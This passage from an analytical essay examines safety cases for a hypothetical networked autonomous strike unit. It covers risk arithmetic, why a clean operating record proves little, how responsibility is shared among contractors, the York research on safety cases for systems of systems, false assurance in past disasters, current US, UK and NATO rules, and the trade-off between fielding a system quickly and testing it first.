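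The combined risk depends mostly on the least certain number. With the invented figures used so far, people who walk into an approved spot cost 0.0002 lives per mission. Now suppose that the unit proposes one target per mission, that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that the commander catches 59 per cent of the errors. The unit then makes

0.1 × 0.41 = 0.041 wrong strikes per mission.

If each occurrence of either hazard kills one person, this hazard kills about 200 times as many people as the other, so halving the smaller risk would barely change the total.

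Operating limits can make a safety case possible when it would otherwise fail. Alexander and colleagues point out that developers don't have to argue that a system is safe in every situation, as long as they know when it isn't. In their example of artificial blood platelets, doctors might have to exclude patients with a stent in a heart artery. Limits on the example unit could likewise forbid firing on market evenings or when a scout is missing. Unlike a doctor checking for a stent, though, the commander can't look up whether the guerrillas have changed their habits since the last classifier trial.

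If a system is too complicated to analyse, its developer may have to change the design or the whole concept. The easiest change for the example unit would be to narrow its use. A safety case that covered the scouts and the search agent only as an unarmed surveillance system would avoid most of the unsupported claims. Engineers might then make a separate case for firing only at a mortar team that a camera has watched continuously since the team fired. Continuous observation largely establishes who the targets are, though a passer-by could still enter the area while the shells are in the air.

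### Why a clean record is not enough

An army might try to avoid these difficulties by pointing to thousands of hours without an accident. If accidents happen at random at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

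Suppose a regulator accepts at most one fatal accident per million hours. The army then needs three million hours of operation without one. Twenty copies of the example unit, running without pause, accumulate about 175,000 hours a year and would take 17 years. A single accident during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 27 years.

Software updates make this worse. If an update every three months changes the classifier or the way approvals work, the twenty units collect only about 44,000 hours on each version. Even a perfect record over that time shows only that the rate is below 7 per 100,000 hours, which is 70 times the limit. If an update changed only the colours on the commander's map, the earlier hours would still count, but the engineers would have to argue that nothing else had changed.

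Hours are also a poor measure of exposure, because the unit spends most of them watching empty hillsides. The same formula can be applied to strikes instead. To show that fewer than one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong people, the army needs 3,000 strikes without a mistake and has to establish who was hit in each one.

An army may also have a clean record because it failed to detect its accidents. If it learns of only a fraction f of them, the upper bound on the accident rate becomes 3/(fn). For Somalia, Airwars estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths where American forces had confirmed five. An army that missed accidents in the same proportion would need between 55 million and 100 million hours without a recorded accident, instead of three million.

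Operating experience is still valuable. Alexander and colleagues give it far more weight than they give to models or tests from before a system enters service, and they want developers to update the safety case whenever experience contradicts it. Operating twenty units for about two months can show that the accident rate is below one per 10,000 hours. A few early accidents can also refute a safety claim, even if no realistic trial could have proved it.

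### Separate certificates and shared risk

If the owners of the unit's eight machines and software agents each prove that their own part causes at most one fatal accident per million hours, the eight parts together could still cause up to eight. None of the proofs covers accidents that arise from interactions between them. Inge and colleagues make a similar point about warships, where safe components aren't enough and the safety case must also show how they work together without interfering with one another.

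Defence Standard 00-056 deals with this mainly by requiring each contractor to record what it assumes about other systems and what the makers of those systems may assume about its own. The standard says that such a scheme "will not be infallible", because contractors can't anticipate every use.

Goal Structuring Notation can connect such assumptions. Each member gets its own safety case, called a module, and a "contract" states which claims one module needs from another. At the culvert, the strike agent's module might need the claim that a camera has seen the target within two minutes of firing. The search agent's module includes only the claim that scouts go wherever something is unidentified. An engineer trying to write the contract would notice the gap before anyone fired, provided that the strike agent's maker had realised that its software depends on a recent image.

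*Eliciting software safety requirements in complex systems* proposes using safety case architectures, which present a safety case as a set of modules, to allocate responsibility for safety analysis across contractual boundaries. In the example unit, the squadron would analyse how its scouts report what they see, and the brigade how long its battery takes to fire.

Changing membership multiplies the work of making a safety case. If both scouts, the battery and a borrowed drone can each be present or absent, the unit has 2⁴ = 16 possible line-ups. The British standard warns contractors against analysing only one configuration. One remedy would be to list the line-ups that the safety case covers and have every weapon lock itself in any other.

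Parts from allies and commercial suppliers come with less evidence. The standard applies equally to off-the-shelf and foreign equipment, so a contractor who relied on another standard must show that it is equivalent or make up the shortfall. But foreign export controls may keep the auditor from seeing the evidence. Where a safety requirement cannot be traced through to a component that uses machine learning, the standard calls for an alternative argument.

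A safety case holds only for the setting it describes, and guerrillas can change that setting. The case should therefore list the signs that its evidence no longer applies. For example, the army could suspend the classifier if the share of flagged people who turn out to be guerrillas falls below a set level.

Someone must also own the total risk. The squadron can accept the risk from its scouts, and the brigade can accept the risk from its battery, but neither can accept the risk of the culvert accident. The headquarters above the commander is the natural owner, though it doesn't control the battery's queue or the companies' software updates. It would at least need the authority to stop the unit from firing whenever another owner changed something without notice.

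### A case for the whole network

Alexander, Despotou and Kelly stated the York position in the title of a 2011 paper, *The Need for SoS Safety Cases*. The group's other work gives reasons for it. Some hazards, like the oversized clot, exist only in the whole system, so no member's safety case covers them. A limit on total risk is also of little use unless someone adds up the risk. Despotou went further and proposed a single "dependability case", because safety is only one of the properties a network needs. Stronger encryption, for instance, might keep out intruders but delay a cancellation.

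This position doesn't depend on whether "system of systems" is a useful category for choosing methods, which Rae and Alexander doubted in the same year. The example unit can kill people in ways that no single owner has analysed, whatever we call it.

A safety case is hard to make in practice because few people have built one for anything like this unit. In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat describe SafeSoS, a process that analyses a network at three levels: its purpose and surroundings, the interactions between its members, and each member alone. They applied it to a quarry where a central system directs a fleet of driverless haulers alongside human-driven machines. But a quarry company can fence off its site and choose its machines, and nobody there is trying to defeat the system.

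In *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2023) still considered it an open question how to assure that one software agent with an active role is adequately safe, let alone several that interact. The York argument shows why the whole system of systems needs a safety case, but it does not show that engineers can complete one.

### Safety work that changes nobody's mind

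A complete safety case could still mislead the people who rely on it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. They searched four disasters or serious incidents for activities that were supposed to reveal danger but left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged.

One case was the battery of the Boeing 787 airliner. The battery's maker short-circuited a single cell by driving a nail through it, and concluded from one documented test that the damage would not spread to other cells. This conclusion influenced the risk calculation, which put the rate of cells venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours. Boeing and the American aviation regulator reviewed the work and missed the problem. Two batteries then failed within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, which is nearly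 400,000 times the calculated limit.

In other cases, people saw a warning and explained it away. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, pressure rose during a test of the well's cement seal, which meant the seal had failed. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" and accepted the result of a different test. The well blew out and 11 people died.

Before the space shuttle mission that preceded Columbia's last flight, a report put the chance of losing foam from a particular area at 1 per cent. Investigators later put it at about 10 per cent. Among other errors, the report had counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss. An army makes the same mistake when it counts a strike as harmless because nobody reported civilian deaths.

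Rae and Alexander chose these cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often such work does no harm. Their idea applies only in hindsight, because a sound review of a safe system also leaves beliefs unchanged. Before an accident, an assessor has to ask how likely the review was to find a problem if there was one.

Suppose that the example unit has an even chance of containing a serious hazard, and that a review finds nothing. If the review would catch such a hazard nine times in ten, the chance that one remains is

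0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the review would catch a hazard only one time in ten, the chance that one remains is still 47 per cent, so the review should reassure hardly anyone. An army could estimate the catch rate by giving reviewers designs with known hazards, such as the culvert accident, and counting how many they find.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins sensibly recommends a better process that looks for ways the system may be unsafe, with no new notation. However, *Safety Cases*, by three researchers from the university that did much to develop safety cases (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins), found little empirical evidence of their benefits.

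### What official documents require in late 2026

The latest public text of US Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. After a software change, testers have to check that safety features still work. The directive does not set an acceptable rate of wrong strikes.

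American programmes also follow MIL-STD-882E, the military's general system-safety standard, which sorts hazards by severity and probability and includes an optional task for analysing a system of systems. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) added deliberately general principles for unmanned systems. It warned that a weapon without direct human control might reach a target that was no longer hostile, which is close to what happened at the culvert.

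In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work duplicated that of others. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office exists to judge weapons independently of the people who want them. A network that spans several services needs that independent judgement more than most systems do.

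Britain's rules put more weight on the safety case. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable artificial intelligence, dates from November 2024 and covers AI systems from planning to retirement, including how teams test them. In September 2026 the ministry revised its general safety rules, *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System Guidance Framework* (2026), to reflect a reorganisation into four top-level areas. A companion document, *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), sets out structures and accountabilities. Such a reorganisation matters to a safety case because the person who accepted a risk may no longer hold the post responsible for it.

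NATO mostly leaves certification to its members. Its 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. An allied drone can therefore arrive in the valley with a national certificate for a different use.

An international standard for such networks is being drafted. *IEC 63187*, an account of the planned standard of that name, explains that existing standards tend to suit single organisations and focus on failures of individual parts. The new standard would pass safety objectives down to each member and pass hazards back up when a member can't control them alone. Voting on the draft of its first part closed on 28 November 2025, according to IEC's project listing, *Systems engineering*. DIN, the German standards body, still listed that part as a draft in August 2026 in *Systems engineering* (2026).

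### The cost of delay and the cost of haste

Armies at war object that making a safety case takes time, and that soldiers die while they wait. An unmanned vehicle that clears a road this month may save a crew that would die before a better-tested one arrived next year. Opponents also adapt, so a drone that spends two years in testing may be obsolete when it arrives.

American policy has moved towards faster fielding. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonel-level commanders buy small drones directly. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. It also set up a board that could waive requirements not set by law.

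The opposing argument is that a force that skips tests in its haste to field a system will discover the faults in combat, where they endanger soldiers and civilians. Testers had found before the 2003 war that the Patriot misclassified targets, but nobody fully corrected the fault, and aircrew died as a result.

A calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the example unit saves two soldiers a month. Without further testing, it accidentally kills one civilian a month, and six months of testing would reduce the rate to one every five months.

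| Length of the war | Net lives saved if fielded now | Net lives saved if tested first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 × (2 − 1) = 12 | 6 × (2 − 0.2) = 10.8 |
| 24 months | 24 × (2 − 1) = 24 | 18 × (2 − 0.2) = 32.4 |

Fielding at once is better than testing first only if the war lasts less than about 13 and a half months. The case for speed is therefore strongest for cheap drones that become obsolete within weeks, as in Ukraine. Guerrilla wars often last years, which favours testing. The calculation treats soldiers' and villagers' lives as interchangeable, although the soldiers gain from early fielding and the villagers bear most of the risk.

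The army could field the system in stages, deploying the scouts at once, running the classifier silently beside them, and connecting the weapons one at a time as evidence accumulates. If it decides to fire before it has that evidence, it should pay for independent investigators to visit every strike site, because otherwise the villagers would bear the risks of a trial that produced no results.
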